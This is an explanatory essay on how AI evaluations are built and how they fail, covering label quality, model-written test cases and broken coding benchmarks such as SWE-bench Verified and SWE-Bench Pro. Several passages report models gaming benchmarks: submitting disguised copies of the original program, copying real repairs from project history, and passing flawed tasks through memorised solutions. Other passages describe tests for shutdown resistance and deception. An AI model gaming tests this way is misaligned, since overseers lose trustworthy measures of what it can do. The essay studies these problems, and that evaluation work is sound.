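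The experts' labels are split at random into two sets, one for evaluating the model and one for training it further, and the process repeats. On two tasks, the experts agreed closely with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 and 0.78. Crowd workers agreed with the experts less, at 0.59 and 0.41, but this comparison used the confusing ads, so the workers may have done better on ordinary ones. Training the larger of two models on a few hundred expert labels instead of about 100,000 crowd labels raised its agreement with the experts from 0.36 to 0.56 on the easier task and from 0.23 to 0.38 on the harder one. The smaller model's agreement barely changed.

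As an evaluation dataset, the experts' half is biased. The software chose its ads because they were difficult, and about 40% of them broke the rules, whereas fewer than 1% of real ads are clickbait. The set can show whether a new model handles borderline ads better, but not how many ads Google gets wrong each day. It may also miss confident mistakes. If the model labels a whole new style of clickbait as harmless, no similar ad will have the opposite label, and the experts may never see an example. Adding a small random sample could bring some of these ads to their attention.

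### Correcting an automatic tagger

Software can also mislabel cases when it is only counting them. A team might want to know what share of its assistant's conversations are medical so that it can weight the results of a stratified sample. If a model tags 14% of them as medical, the team needs to know how often the tagger is wrong before using that figure as the weight.

For this it needs the tagger's sensitivity, which is the share of truly medical conversations that it tags, and its specificity, which is the share of other conversations that it correctly leaves alone. People can estimate both by labelling a random sample without seeing the tags. Say the sensitivity is 90% and the specificity is 95%. The tagged conversations are a mixture of correct tags and false alarms:

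tagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives

true share = (tagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With these numbers, the true share is

(0.14 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.09 / 0.85 ≈ 10.6%

In a collection of 10,000 conversations, about 1,059 would be medical, and the tagger would find 953 of them. It would also tag 5% of the other 8,941, or 447, as medical. Nearly a third of its 1,400 tags would be wrong.

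The correction is only as good as the human sample. If people label 500 random conversations, about 53 will be medical, so the estimated sensitivity has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The margin for specificity is only about two points, because it rests on some 447 conversations, yet it has the larger effect on the result:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Estimated true share |
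|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 10.6% |
| 82% | 95% | 11.7% |
| 98% | 95% | 9.7% |
| 90% | 93% | 8.4% |
| 90% | 97% | 12.6% |

The method can fail for rarer topics. If the same tagger marked 4% of conversations, the formula would give an impossible true share of about −1%, because false alarms alone should have produced 5%. The estimate of specificity must therefore be slightly off, and the team would need many more human labels to learn anything about the topic.

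The team can reuse the two error rates next month if the tagger and the kinds of conversation stay much the same. It should check them again if it changes the tagger's instructions or if users start asking different medical questions. The human labels also have to be sound, because the formula treats them as the truth. If two doctors disagree about whether a question on protein powder is medical, the corrected figure depends on which doctor did the labelling.

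The formula corrects the total but not the individual tags. A team that draws 100 medical test cases from the tagged conversations should expect about 32 that aren't medical, which somebody has to remove. The 106 medical conversations that the tagger missed are harder to handle, because they probably aren't a random selection. They might include a user who asks for help with a letter to an employer and mentions in passing that the chest pains have come back. To find conversations like this, people have to read some of the untagged ones.

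## Can language models write the test cases?

Software that searches old conversations can only find requests that somebody has already made. A language model can write new ones in seconds, along with much of the material used to score the answers. The online shop might use a model for four jobs.

| What the model writes | Example at the shop | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| New versions of a human-written case | A real refund request with a different purchase date | The original case and a rule for what may change |
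| Questions based on a document | Questions and answers about the returns policy | The document, and a check that the answers follow from it |
| Scenarios based on a description | A stranger tries to get another customer's address | The behaviour to look for, and a decision about what counts as bad |
| Scoring material | Wrong options for a multiple-choice question, or code that checks whether a refund went through | The question or working system, and a check that good answers pass |

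Errors in scoring material probably do the most damage. An oddly worded scenario may still produce a revealing reply, but if an option marked wrong is actually right, a model can lose marks for choosing it.

### From yes-or-no questions to simulated conversations

Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) made the idea well known with *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, for which they generated 154 datasets. For many of these, the researchers described a trait, such as a desire to avoid being shut down, and a language model wrote statements that someone with the trait would agree with and others they would reject. The researchers then asked the model under test whether it agreed with each statement. For more complicated formats, such as sentences that test for gender bias about occupations, they split the writing and filtering into several stages.

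Crowd workers rated the test cases as highly relevant and agreed with 90–100% of the labels, sometimes a higher share than for comparable human-written datasets. The datasets also led to discoveries, including that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back to them.

But the crowd workers checked whether each statement matched its label, which doesn't establish construct validity. A model might answer that it wouldn't resist being shut down but still resist during a long task. An answer that it would resist might only be an imitation of science fiction. Questions like these also look like tests, which makes evaluation awareness more likely.

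Anthropic's later tools test how models behave in simulated situations. With Petri, released in October 2025, a researcher writes a short description of a situation. One model plays the user and simulates any tool responses, often over many turns, while the model under test responds. A grader model scores the whole conversation for qualities such as deception. Bloom, released that December, starts from a description of one behaviour and, optionally, example conversations. It analyses what the behaviour might look like, generates and runs many scenarios, and estimates how often the behaviour occurs and how severe it is. Petri is therefore better suited to exploring what might go wrong, and Bloom to measuring a problem already identified.

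People using these tools write a few sentences instead of every test case, and those sentences shape hundreds of conversations. If a researcher describes flattery as "agreeing with the user", Bloom may produce scenarios in which the user is right and agreement is the best response. Someone has to read a sample of the conversations to notice this.

### Two human-written datasets, recreated by a model

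*What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) compares model-written questions with human ones by having GPT-4 Turbo recreate parts of two reading tests that crowd workers had written from Wikipedia passages. DROP's questions require counting, arithmetic or comparison. CondaQA tests whether a model understands negation. In one passage, a man lost nearly everything in a fire, with the exception of a guitar and a car, and the question is whether he could still use the guitar. CondaQA also includes edited versions of each passage, such as one in which the guitar burned too, so that a model can't do well by guessing from a few words.

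The instructions for the original crowd workers made poor prompts, so the researchers wrote new ones. At first, only 6 of 16 CondaQA questions and 4 of 16 DROP questions were valid, meaning that they followed the original guidelines. The researchers then had the model write eight questions for each passage and kept the first that passed a series of checks, each done by a separate model call. After several rounds of changes, one of the researchers judged 73% of 114 CondaQA questions and 89% of 100 DROP questions valid. The final DROP prompt had scored 100% on the sample of 16, so such a small check can mislead.

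Sixteen language-processing researchers also compared human and generated material. They generally judged that the generated material followed the guidelines better, though the differences were often tiny. They rated 65% of the generated CondaQA questions valid and 58% of the human ones, a difference of two questions out of 31.

To compare difficulty, Gill and colleagues kept only generated questions that one of the researchers considered valid and that at least two of three paid annotators answered the same way. They then tested five models. Each cell below gives the score on the human-written version, then the score on the generated one. A "full set" is one question asked about the original passage and its three edited versions, and a model must get all four right.

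| Model | CondaQA, single questions | CondaQA, full sets | DROP, single questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 → 79.7 | 39.5 → 45.5 | 59.3 → 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 → 84.1 | 37.2 → 47.7 | 61.7 → 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 → 83.1 | 41.9 → 52.3 | 74.3 → 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 → 81.4 | 51.2 → 36.4 | 50.5 → 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 → 76.3 | 39.5 → 38.6 | 57.9 → 75.8 |

All five models scored higher on the generated single questions in both datasets. The ranking changed on CondaQA, where GPT-4o rose from last to first on single questions and Llama fell from first to last on full sets. Gill and colleagues conclude that model-written datasets can't yet replace human-written ones, even just for comparing models.

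The evidence that the generated questions were easier is good for CondaQA but weaker for DROP. The human-written DROP sample was unusually hard because it contained only questions that experts had chosen to turn into more complex versions. On 1,000 other human-written DROP questions, GPT-4o scored 83.1, almost the same as its 84.8 on the generated ones. Removing questions that people disagreed about may also have made the generated sets easier.

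The conclusion about rankings seems too strong. The five models' order on single DROP questions didn't change, and the generated version of CondaQA had only 44 full sets, so each score has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

Recent studies of software testing have found a similar gap between validity and usefulness in tests written by much newer models. In *TestSuiteBench*, Vechev (2026) gave coding agents detailed specifications of 165 applications and had them write complete sets of tests. Most of the tests were valid, with about 88% passing on a correct version of the application. But when the researchers planted small faults, each breaking a single requirement, even the best agents' tests caught fewer than 60% of them. The comparison may favour the existing tests, since about three-quarters of the faults were ones that exactly one existing test could catch, but missing so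 many is still a serious weakness. The agents were better at writing the software itself, and their versions of the applications passed 82% of the existing tests.

In *SpecEngineeringBench* (Zhang, 2026), seven leading coding agents wrote tests for real Python projects with known defects. Their tests scored 91% for validity and ran 80% of the relevant code, but scored only 26% for exposing the defects. A test can run a faulty line of code without checking the result that the fault changes.

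### Narrow variety

Model-written test cases can each be valid and still be too similar to one another. When Gill and colleagues generated DROP questions, their prompt described nine kinds of reasoning, including several whose answers are names or phrases. Yet 96.6% of their final questions had numerical answers, compared with 61.6% in the original test set. The generated CondaQA questions averaged 18 words, compared with 27 for the originals. Someone reading the questions one at a time wouldn't notice either pattern.

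The agents' tests in Vechev also missed faults partly because they lacked variety, often leaving out important combinations of inputs. At the shop, a model might test a sale item and a late return separately, but not a sale item returned late.

People have habits too. Crowd workers are often paid by the question, so they have a reason to reuse a pattern that works. But a dataset written by 50 people reflects 50 sets of habits, while one written by a single model may repeat the same few patterns thousands of times.

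Rudd and colleagues suggest asking the model to write as different kinds of people, or raising its "temperature", which makes less likely words more common. They also mention methods that repeatedly rewrite prompts to make them more complex or varied. These methods should help with wording, but a model asked to write as an elderly patient will still only approximate what elderly patients say. A more reliable approach is to list the features that matter, such as the type of item and the age of the order, and count how many combinations the cases cover.

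### Cases that favour the model that wrote them

A language model may have an advantage on a test it wrote. Its questions are unlikely to cover topics missing from its training data, and if it also wrote the reference answers, its errors would be marked correct and a more accurate model would lose marks for the right answer. Gill and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad, *Efficacy of synthetic data as a benchmark*, which reported that models got inflated scores on tasks they had generated themselves.

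The results from Gill and colleagues are less clear. GPT-4 Turbo wrote all the generated questions, but on both datasets it gained less from them than GPT-4o did. But on the full sets in CondaQA, all three OpenAI models did better on the generated version, while the two models from other companies did worse. This would make sense if a model's questions are easier for closely related models, but the sample is so small that the pattern could be due to chance.

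A team can measure this effect by having each model write part of the dataset. Suppose the shop is choosing between two assistants:

| | Cases written by A | Cases written by B |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 90% | 84% |
| Assistant B | 85% | 91% |

Each assistant wins on the cases it wrote, A by five points and B by seven. If both get the same advantage from writing the cases, that advantage is six points, and B is really ahead by one. A shop that used only A's cases would choose the wrong assistant. Having a third model write all the cases avoids direct self-favouring, unless that model is closely related to one of the assistants.

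### Wrong options that are right

MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark from 2024, used GPT-4 Turbo to write more wrong answers for questions that mostly had four options, so that most had ten. This reduced the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 10%.

Writing new wrong options is hard because many exam questions work only with their original options. For example, "Which of these is a prime number?" has one correct answer if the options are 4, 6, 7 and 9. If a model adds 11, the question has two correct answers. Even a low error rate adds up over several options. If each of six new options has a 2% chance of being correct, about 11% of questions will have more than one correct answer (1 − 0.98⁶).

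To guard against this problem, MMLU-Pro used another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to search for added options that might be correct, and experts reviewed the ones Gemini flagged. This must have removed many errors, but experts had little chance of catching an option that both models wrongly considered false.

Some mistakes remained in MMLU-Pro. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026), which applies a statistical method from exam design, lists problems with MMLU-Pro's answer key among the errors that later benchmarks copied. Some of these problems may have come from the original questions, so they don't show how often the added options caused errors.

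Similar problems arise when a rule decides in advance which answer is worse. In one geometry question from RM-Bench, a benchmark for models that score answers, both answers correctly give an angle as 37°, but the benchmark counts only the shorter one as right.

### ProgramBench and its 248,853 tests

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) uses model-written tests on a far larger scale. AI agents get a working program and its documentation, but not its source code, and must write a new program that behaves the same way. The 200 programs range from small utilities to FFmpeg, which processes video. The new version can use any programming language, so tests that look inside the original code would be useless. The researchers therefore had an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 write tests of what each program does.

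The agent explores a program, its source code and any existing tests. It then runs the program on various inputs and records the outputs as the expected answers. These answers are correct by definition, since the task is to copy the program's behaviour, bugs included. The agent also tracks which lines of code its tests run, and writes more tests to cover the lines they missed.

Software then flags tests that check too little, such as those that only check whether the program finished without crashing, and the agent has to revise them. The researchers also use automatic checks to discard any test that the original program doesn't pass consistently or that a dummy program can pass. Flagging and revising weak tests reduced the share of tests that a dummy program could pass from 18.5% to 3.7%, and the researchers then removed those that remained.

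In a sample of 100 programs, the agent's tests ran 80% of the code on average, compared with 57% for the developers' own tests. But many of the developers' tests only check small parts of a program. On 12 programs with tests of overall behaviour, the developers' tests ran slightly more of the code than the agent's, 66% compared with 62%.

These results are impressive for tests that took little human time, but Zhang found that tests can run most of the relevant code and still miss most of the defects. The dummy check is also easy to pass, because a test can reject a trivially wrong program and still accept one with a subtle error. Planting faults, as Vechev did, would be a stronger check.

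In *Thoughts on ProgramBench Part 1*, nickcheng0921 (2026) found that the tests for cmatrix, a program that fills the screen with falling characters, mostly check its command-line options and not the animation that people run it for. None of the nine models in the original study passed every test for any program. GPT-5.5 later became the first model to do so, on cmatrix, according to Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2*, a podcast interview with Yang. Passing every test is still an achievement, but it may be weak evidence that the animation looks right.

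Vetto, a company that sells this kind of data, audited the released tasks and built 50 of its own. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* describes problems with duplicate tests, the agents' environment, "hackability" and fairness. Vetto has a commercial interest in finding faults, so its audit isn't independent, but all four problems are plausible and some are easy to see in the original design.

Duplicate tests distort partial scores. If 60 of a program's 100 tests check its help screen, an agent that reproduces only the help screen scores 60%. Yang and colleagues themselves warn that the share of tests passed does not reliably show how much of a program works.

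Flaws in the environment can give away the answer. In early versions of ProgramBench, a model had to delete the source code before the test began, but it often missed hidden files that revealed how the program worked. ProgramBench fixed this by copying only the finished program into a clean environment. An environment is hackable if an agent can earn points without doing the task, for instance by submitting a lightly disguised copy of the original program. ProgramBench deletes copies of the original before scoring to prevent this trick.

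Fairness is harder to guarantee, because the agent that wrote the tests could read source code that the agents taking them can't see. Yang and colleagues checked all 200 tasks and found no test that used a command missing from the documentation. Outside readers dispute this, pointing to two undocumented commands in the tests for seqtk, a tool for handling genetic sequences. Even a few unfair tests matter when an agent has to pass every test. The median program has 770 tests, so if one test in 1,000 were unfair, it would have about a 54% chance of including at least one unfair test.

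Vetto's solution uses even more model-written material and more human review. Five models write tests in up to 15 separate attempts, and software removes duplicates. Other models look for flaws and repair them, and people decide the ambiguous cases and give final approval. Using several models should increase variety and reduce self-favouring. But the models that review the tests may miss the same things as the models that wrote them, so the human decisions remain important.

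### Why did Petri and WildChat agree?

Invented scenarios can produce nearly the same ranking as real conversations. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 prompts from WildChat. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each reply contained misaligned behaviour, without using a fixed list of categories. Eleven of the models also appeared in published Petri results.

The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.973, where 1 means an identical order, and put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. With 11 models and no ties, both figures are consistent with one model being two places higher in one ranking than in the other, and the other ten being in the same order.

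This is surprising because the two methods are so different. Petri's scenarios are long, artificial and designed to provoke serious misbehaviour, such as deceiving people or undermining oversight, while most of the WildChat conversations are short and ordinary.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. Ordinary conversations may reveal something general about a model's safety that also affects how it behaves when the stakes are high. The more cautious explanation is that common, less serious faults may largely determine Petri's overall scores too. A model that invents facts or goes along with bad requests would then do poorly in both rankings, and their agreement would be little evidence about rare, dangerous behaviour. The researchers don't know which explanation is right, but comparing the rankings on Petri's most serious failures alone would help to tell.

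Release date alone could also explain much of the agreement. Both methods showed a similar trend over time, which would be expected if newer models tend to do better on any safety test. Sheahan and Carroll also had to infer some of the model names in the Petri results from release dates.

The researchers acknowledge that the grader could have distorted the WildChat ranking by favouring other OpenAI models. Replacing it with o3 barely changed the order, but this does little to rule out a shared bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model. The close match with Petri, an Anthropic tool, is somewhat more reassuring. The comparison is good evidence that invented scenarios can rank models sensibly, but not that they predict how often a model misbehaves in real use.

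### Where generated cases help most

Generating test cases is most useful when there would otherwise be almost none. A new product has no message log, and even established software may lack tests, as 59 of the 200 programs in ProgramBench did. The clinic could have a model read its appointment rules and draft several hundred questions before the medical assistant launches. The answers would be easy to check against the rules, and obvious failures would show up before any patient saw them.

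Models are also useful for writing cases about rare conditions, provided that an expert supplies the medical judgement. A doctor could write one case about a child who has swallowed a button battery, and a model could produce versions in which the parent is unsure what the child swallowed, mentions it only in passing or misspells "battery". The doctor would then check that the right advice hasn't changed. Fifty versions are still a weaker test than 50 different emergencies, because an assistant that doesn't know button batteries are dangerous may fail every version.

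Models also save a lot of time on controlled variations, where the team changes one detail and knows how the answer should change. Suppose the shop accepts returns for 30 days, except for sale items. A model could rewrite one customer's message for days 29, 30 and 31, each with a sale item and a full-price one. Of these six customers, only the two returning full-price items on days 29 and 30 should get a refund, and ordinary code can work that out. If the assistant gets day 29 right and day 31 wrong, the shop knows to fix how it applies the 30-day limit.

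Models make simple changes more reliably than complicated ones. In a sample that Gill and colleagues checked, 90% of the CondaQA passages the model had reworded were valid, compared with only 53% of the DROP questions to which it had added a reasoning step. They recommend generated cases for cheap, large-scale checks of specific abilities, and human-written ones for unusual and complex situations. The shop could generate the return dates and ask its support staff to write up the strangest refund disputes they remember.

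## Why did expert-checked coding benchmarks still contain broken tasks?

Test cases taken from real work can be as faulty as generated ones, even after experts have checked them. The best-documented examples are two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Both use tasks from real software projects, and people reviewed them before release. In 2026, OpenAI found that at least 16% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken.

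### How an old bug fix becomes a test case

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* by turning past repairs to open-source software into test cases. They began with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that edited the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after each change and kept only the tasks where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

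The model under test receives the issue text and the code from before the repair, and writes its own change without seeing the tests. Software then runs the tests that failed before the original repair and passed after it, to check whether the problem is gone, and other tests that passed both before and after, to check whether the change broke anything else. The model's change has to pass all of them.

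This takes little effort and produces realistic tasks with automatic scoring. But the developers wrote the tests to check their own repair, often after a discussion that the model can't read. In one task from scikit-learn, a machine learning library, a user complains that a setting called "copy" has no effect. The hidden test requires a warning that the setting is out of date, in the exact words the developers had agreed on, so an engineer who made the setting work instead would fail.

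### From 1,699 tasks to 500

OpenAI worked with the benchmark's creators to remove tasks like this one. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 Python developers screened 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how unclear the description was and how likely the tests were to reject a reasonable solution. If any of the three gave a 2 or a 3, OpenAI removed the task.

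The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these and a few other problems. It chose the final 500 from the roughly 539 that remained, keeping as many of the hardest as possible. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Some of that rise came from the new benchmark's larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the screening had removed impossible tasks.

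The screening was careful. Developers had to pass a trial based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had already labelled, and had to explain their ratings in writing. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* warned them about tests that rely on a function name or error message missing from the task description.

### What the reviewers missed

By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, and progress had slowed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined the 138 tasks that an older model, o3, hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details specific to one solution. In 26, the tests checked for something the task description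 didn't mention. The remaining seven had other problems.

One of the 49 comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user asks for its diagrams to show the type of each variable, using the type labels that programmers can add to their code. The original repair happened to include a new function called "get_annotation", and the hidden tests load that function by name. A model that makes the diagrams correct but gives its function another name fails before the tests check any diagram.

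A task from sympy, a mathematics library, has the other common flaw. The original pull request fixed three problems with a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic, but the task describes only one of them, a missing root of zero. The tests cover all three, so models often fixed the missing root and still failed.

OpenAI found flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks it audited, or 59.4%. It chose those tasks because they were hard to pass, and an unfair test makes a task hard to pass, so the figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. At least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed, and the true share is probably higher. OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks, and some of those may have the opposite flaw, with tests so lenient that a wrong solution passes.

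There is some evidence that the tests are lenient. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would have refused about half of the AI-written solutions that passed the tests. Passing the tests is therefore a lower standard than satisfying the maintainers, but maintainers also refuse changes for poor style, so some of the refused solutions may have been correct.

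A flaw could get through the 2024 screening only if all three developers missed it or considered it minor, so 82 flawed tasks seems like a lot. Part of the explanation is that so many of the original tasks were flawed. The developers removed about 1,160 tasks and kept about 539. If 16.4% of those 539 were flawed, about 88 got through, or 7% of the 1,248 flawed tasks in the sample. Three independent reviewers would let through 7% if each missed 41% of the flaws (0.41³ ≈ 0.07). The screening would have caught 93% of the flawed tasks, but the sample had so few sound tasks that the missed ones made up about a sixth of those kept. This calculation assumes that every removed task was flawed. OpenAI thinks the screening removed some good tasks, in which case the developers missed an even larger share of the real flaws.

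The method of review probably contributed too. The instructions asked developers to read the original repair and its tests, but did not ask them to write and run a different solution, as the maintainers who built FrontierCode later had to do. Someone who has just read a repair containing "get_annotation" may find the name so natural that they forget others wouldn't know it without seeing the repair. Reviewers in 2024 also couldn't treat a failure as a reason to suspect the test, because models failed most tasks. The 2026 reviewers knew to check the tasks that a much stronger model had repeatedly failed.

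### Contamination

The second problem OpenAI found was contamination, a model's exposure during training to test cases or their solutions. SWE-bench's issues and repairs come from public websites that AI developers use for training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, and all three could reproduce exact details of some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from a changed file word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the changed lines of another repair when given only the task's ID. This is strong evidence that the models had been trained on some of the tasks, but OpenAI didn't publish how many.

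Outside researchers have tried to measure how much of the benchmark models have memorised. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models could recall the paths of files in the benchmark up to 76% of the time, compared with up to 53% for files from elsewhere. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had experts reveal each task's description to a model a little at a time and check whether it produced details it hadn't yet been shown. Every model they tested did so on more than 65% of the tasks. That figure includes cases where a model only named the file that needed changing, which a programmer who knew the project might guess. Each model recalled lines of the repair, or details of the tests, on more than 18% of the tasks.

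Chen and colleagues also measured how much this familiarity helps by disguising each project without changing what its code does. Their software reworded the issue, renamed files and functions (so that "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite"), reordered parts of files and rewrote the code near the bug. Four models' scores fell by between 6.0 and 14.4 percentage points. They also tested three of the models with one kind of disguise at a time. Renaming lowered scores the most, and rewording the issue had little or no effect.

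Scores might have fallen because unfamiliar names make code harder to understand. To check this, the researchers disguised 110 tasks created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini, and the model solved 19 (17.27%) with or without the disguise. This supports the contamination explanation, but the sample is small. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise lowered the same model's score by about a quarter. A similar drop on the new tasks would have been only four or five tasks, and chance could have hidden a loss that small. Some of the lost points may also have been deserved. A programmer who knows a popular project well fixes its bugs faster, and a company that uses that project would benefit from a model with the same knowledge. But if the company's own code is private, the score would overstate how well the model would do on it.

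Contamination makes unfair tests worse, because a model that has memorized the original fix can meet requirements missing from the task description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them required adding an option called "edit_only" to Django, a toolkit for building websites. The description didn't clearly ask for this option, but the model's reasoning included the fact that it was probably added in a later version of Django. A better programmer who hadn't seen that version might have failed the task.

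In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, according to a comment on *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*. It failed only about 30 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 50 of the 82 that OpenAI had found flawed. It may have remembered some of the solutions and guessed others. *Section 6*, a set of notes on the system card, says that the model kept its lead however strictly Anthropic filtered out tasks with signs of memorisation. That is good evidence that Mythos Preview is a better programmer than earlier models, but it doesn't show how many of the flawed tasks a model could pass if it hadn't seen them in training.

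### SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which seemed to address both problems. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. Of these tasks, 731 are public and the rest are private, including 276 from code that the researchers bought from start-ups. The public tasks come from projects whose licences place legal conditions on reusing the code, which the researchers hoped would discourage AI companies from training on it. The tasks are also larger, with the original repairs changing an average of 107 lines across about four files.

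To make the tests fair, people added a list of requirements to each task and, where necessary, the names of the functions that the tests use. They also reviewed the tests and dropped any that were irrelevant or too broad. GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the tasks with the added details and 8.4% without them. Deng and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to tests that reject valid solutions, though detailed instructions also leave the model less to work out.

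Between the benchmark's release and OpenAI's audit in July 2026, the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI first used software to check the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks, and flagged 286 as possibly broken. The flagged tasks then went through two reviews.

In one review, AI agents investigated each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and read the rest of the project's code, which helped them distinguish real gaps in the instructions from those a good programmer could fill by exploring the project. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. In the other review, five experienced engineers examined each task and formed their own opinions before seeing the software's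 analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI's headline estimate of about 30% lies between the two.

OpenAI sorted the flaws into four kinds. The first two are new names for the main flaws in SWE-bench Verified.

| Flaw | Example | Likely effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The pylint tests need a function name that the description doesn't give | Too low |
| Underspecified instructions | The sympy description leaves out two of the three problems tested | Too low |
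| Low-coverage tests | The tests check only part of the feature, so an incomplete solution passes | Too high |
| Misleading instructions | The description asks for one space, but the test requires two | Too low |

The example with the spaces comes from Open Library, an online book catalogue, and appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

The engineers and the agents disagreed most about low-coverage tests. Low coverage was the engineers' most common choice of main flaw in 9.4% of the public tasks, while the agent review chose it in 4.1%. Agents may flag it less often because a missing check produces no error message, whereas a strict test produces failed attempts that they can investigate. To notice a missing check, a reviewer has to imagine what the feature should do and look for behaviour the tests don't cover. The engineers were also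 more likely than the agents to find several flaws in one task.

The two totals are less independent than they seem, because the engineers reviewed only the 286 tasks that software had flagged, not the other 445. If 5% of those 445 were broken, that would add about 22 tasks and bring the engineers' total to 37%. Reviewing even 60 random unflagged tasks would have helped, because if none were broken, the share of broken tasks among the 445 would probably be no more than about 5%. OpenAI also doesn't explain why the engineers' total leaves out 37 of the 286 flagged tasks, even though it says that "not broken" wasn't the engineers' most common label for any of them.

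### An audit that found different flaws

Some of these problems were public months earlier. jonathanpgabor, in *Every Benchmark is Broken*, had used a language model to audit another coding benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0. In February the same writer audited 100 random SWE-Bench Pro tasks with Claude's help and posted the results on the forum LessWrong, urging developers not to adopt the benchmark. The most common problem in that sample was lenient tests. One task required a discussion forum to let users register without an email address, but both relevant tests supplied one. In another task, the original developers had mistakenly made "is not one of" behave like "is one of". They later fixed the bug, but the benchmark used tests from before the fix, so a model had to reproduce the bug to pass.

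This audit probably found more leniency partly because it used a random sample. A search that starts from models' failures will mostly find tests that are too strict. But Claude made many of the judgements, and 100 tasks is a small sample, so the audit is better evidence that lenient tests are common than of how common they are.

### How could models score 80.3%?

A model can score above 70% even if 30% of the tasks are broken, because it can pass some of the broken ones. The best model passed about 587 of the 731 tasks and failed 144. Even if all 144 failures were among the 249 tasks the engineers judged broken, the model still passed at least 105 of those tasks.

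One reason is that models can still pass some broken tasks. Low-coverage tests make a task easier to pass, and the engineers considered this the main flaw in about 69 tasks. A model can also sometimes guess what a strict test requires, for instance by following the naming habits in nearby code. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June because some models had copied the real repair from the project's history, which was available during the test. This differs from contamination because the model doesn't need to have seen the repair in training. Contamination was also a concern, and *SWE Atlas* (2026) notes that Anthropic screened both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro for memorised tasks when it released Claude Opus 4.7.

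A rough check suggests that honest programming can't easily explain the whole 80.3% score. Datacurve, a company with a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, ran ten model configurations on 30 random SWE-Bench Pro tasks and had a language model judge the solutions. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reports that SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. At those rates, even a model that solved every task would score only 76%. Datacurve had a commercial reason to find faults, and 30 tasks are too few to estimate the error rates precisely, so the 80.3% score is a reason to look for copying or memorisation but not proof of either.

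The flaws can also favour one model over another, so dividing every score by 0.7 would not correct for them. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, scored 31 points on SWE-Bench Pro, against 64 to 84 on other tests. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE, Codex rose from 65 to 76 points in the overall index and passed Claude Code with Opus 4.8.

### Clear instructions or realistic ones?

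More detailed instructions make tests fairer, but they also make the task less like real work. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 100 tasks from 12 open-source projects, tries to avoid this trade-off. For comparison, its website shows a SWE-Bench Pro task about adding Google Books as a data source for Open Library. The instructions run to 6,008 characters and contain about 39 names of functions, files and other pieces of code. A request in the new benchmark's style has 639 characters and no such names, and looks like a chat message between colleagues.

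Short requests leave many decisions to the model. One task asks for a way to run a test in several steps. The original solution identified such a test by a folder called "steps", but "phases" would have worked equally well. A benchmark test written in advance has to assume one of these names. Snorkel AI therefore has an expert write a general recipe for checking the behaviour. After the model submits its solution, an AI agent turns the recipe into tests that fit that solution. Another model reviews the tests, and ordinary software runs them.

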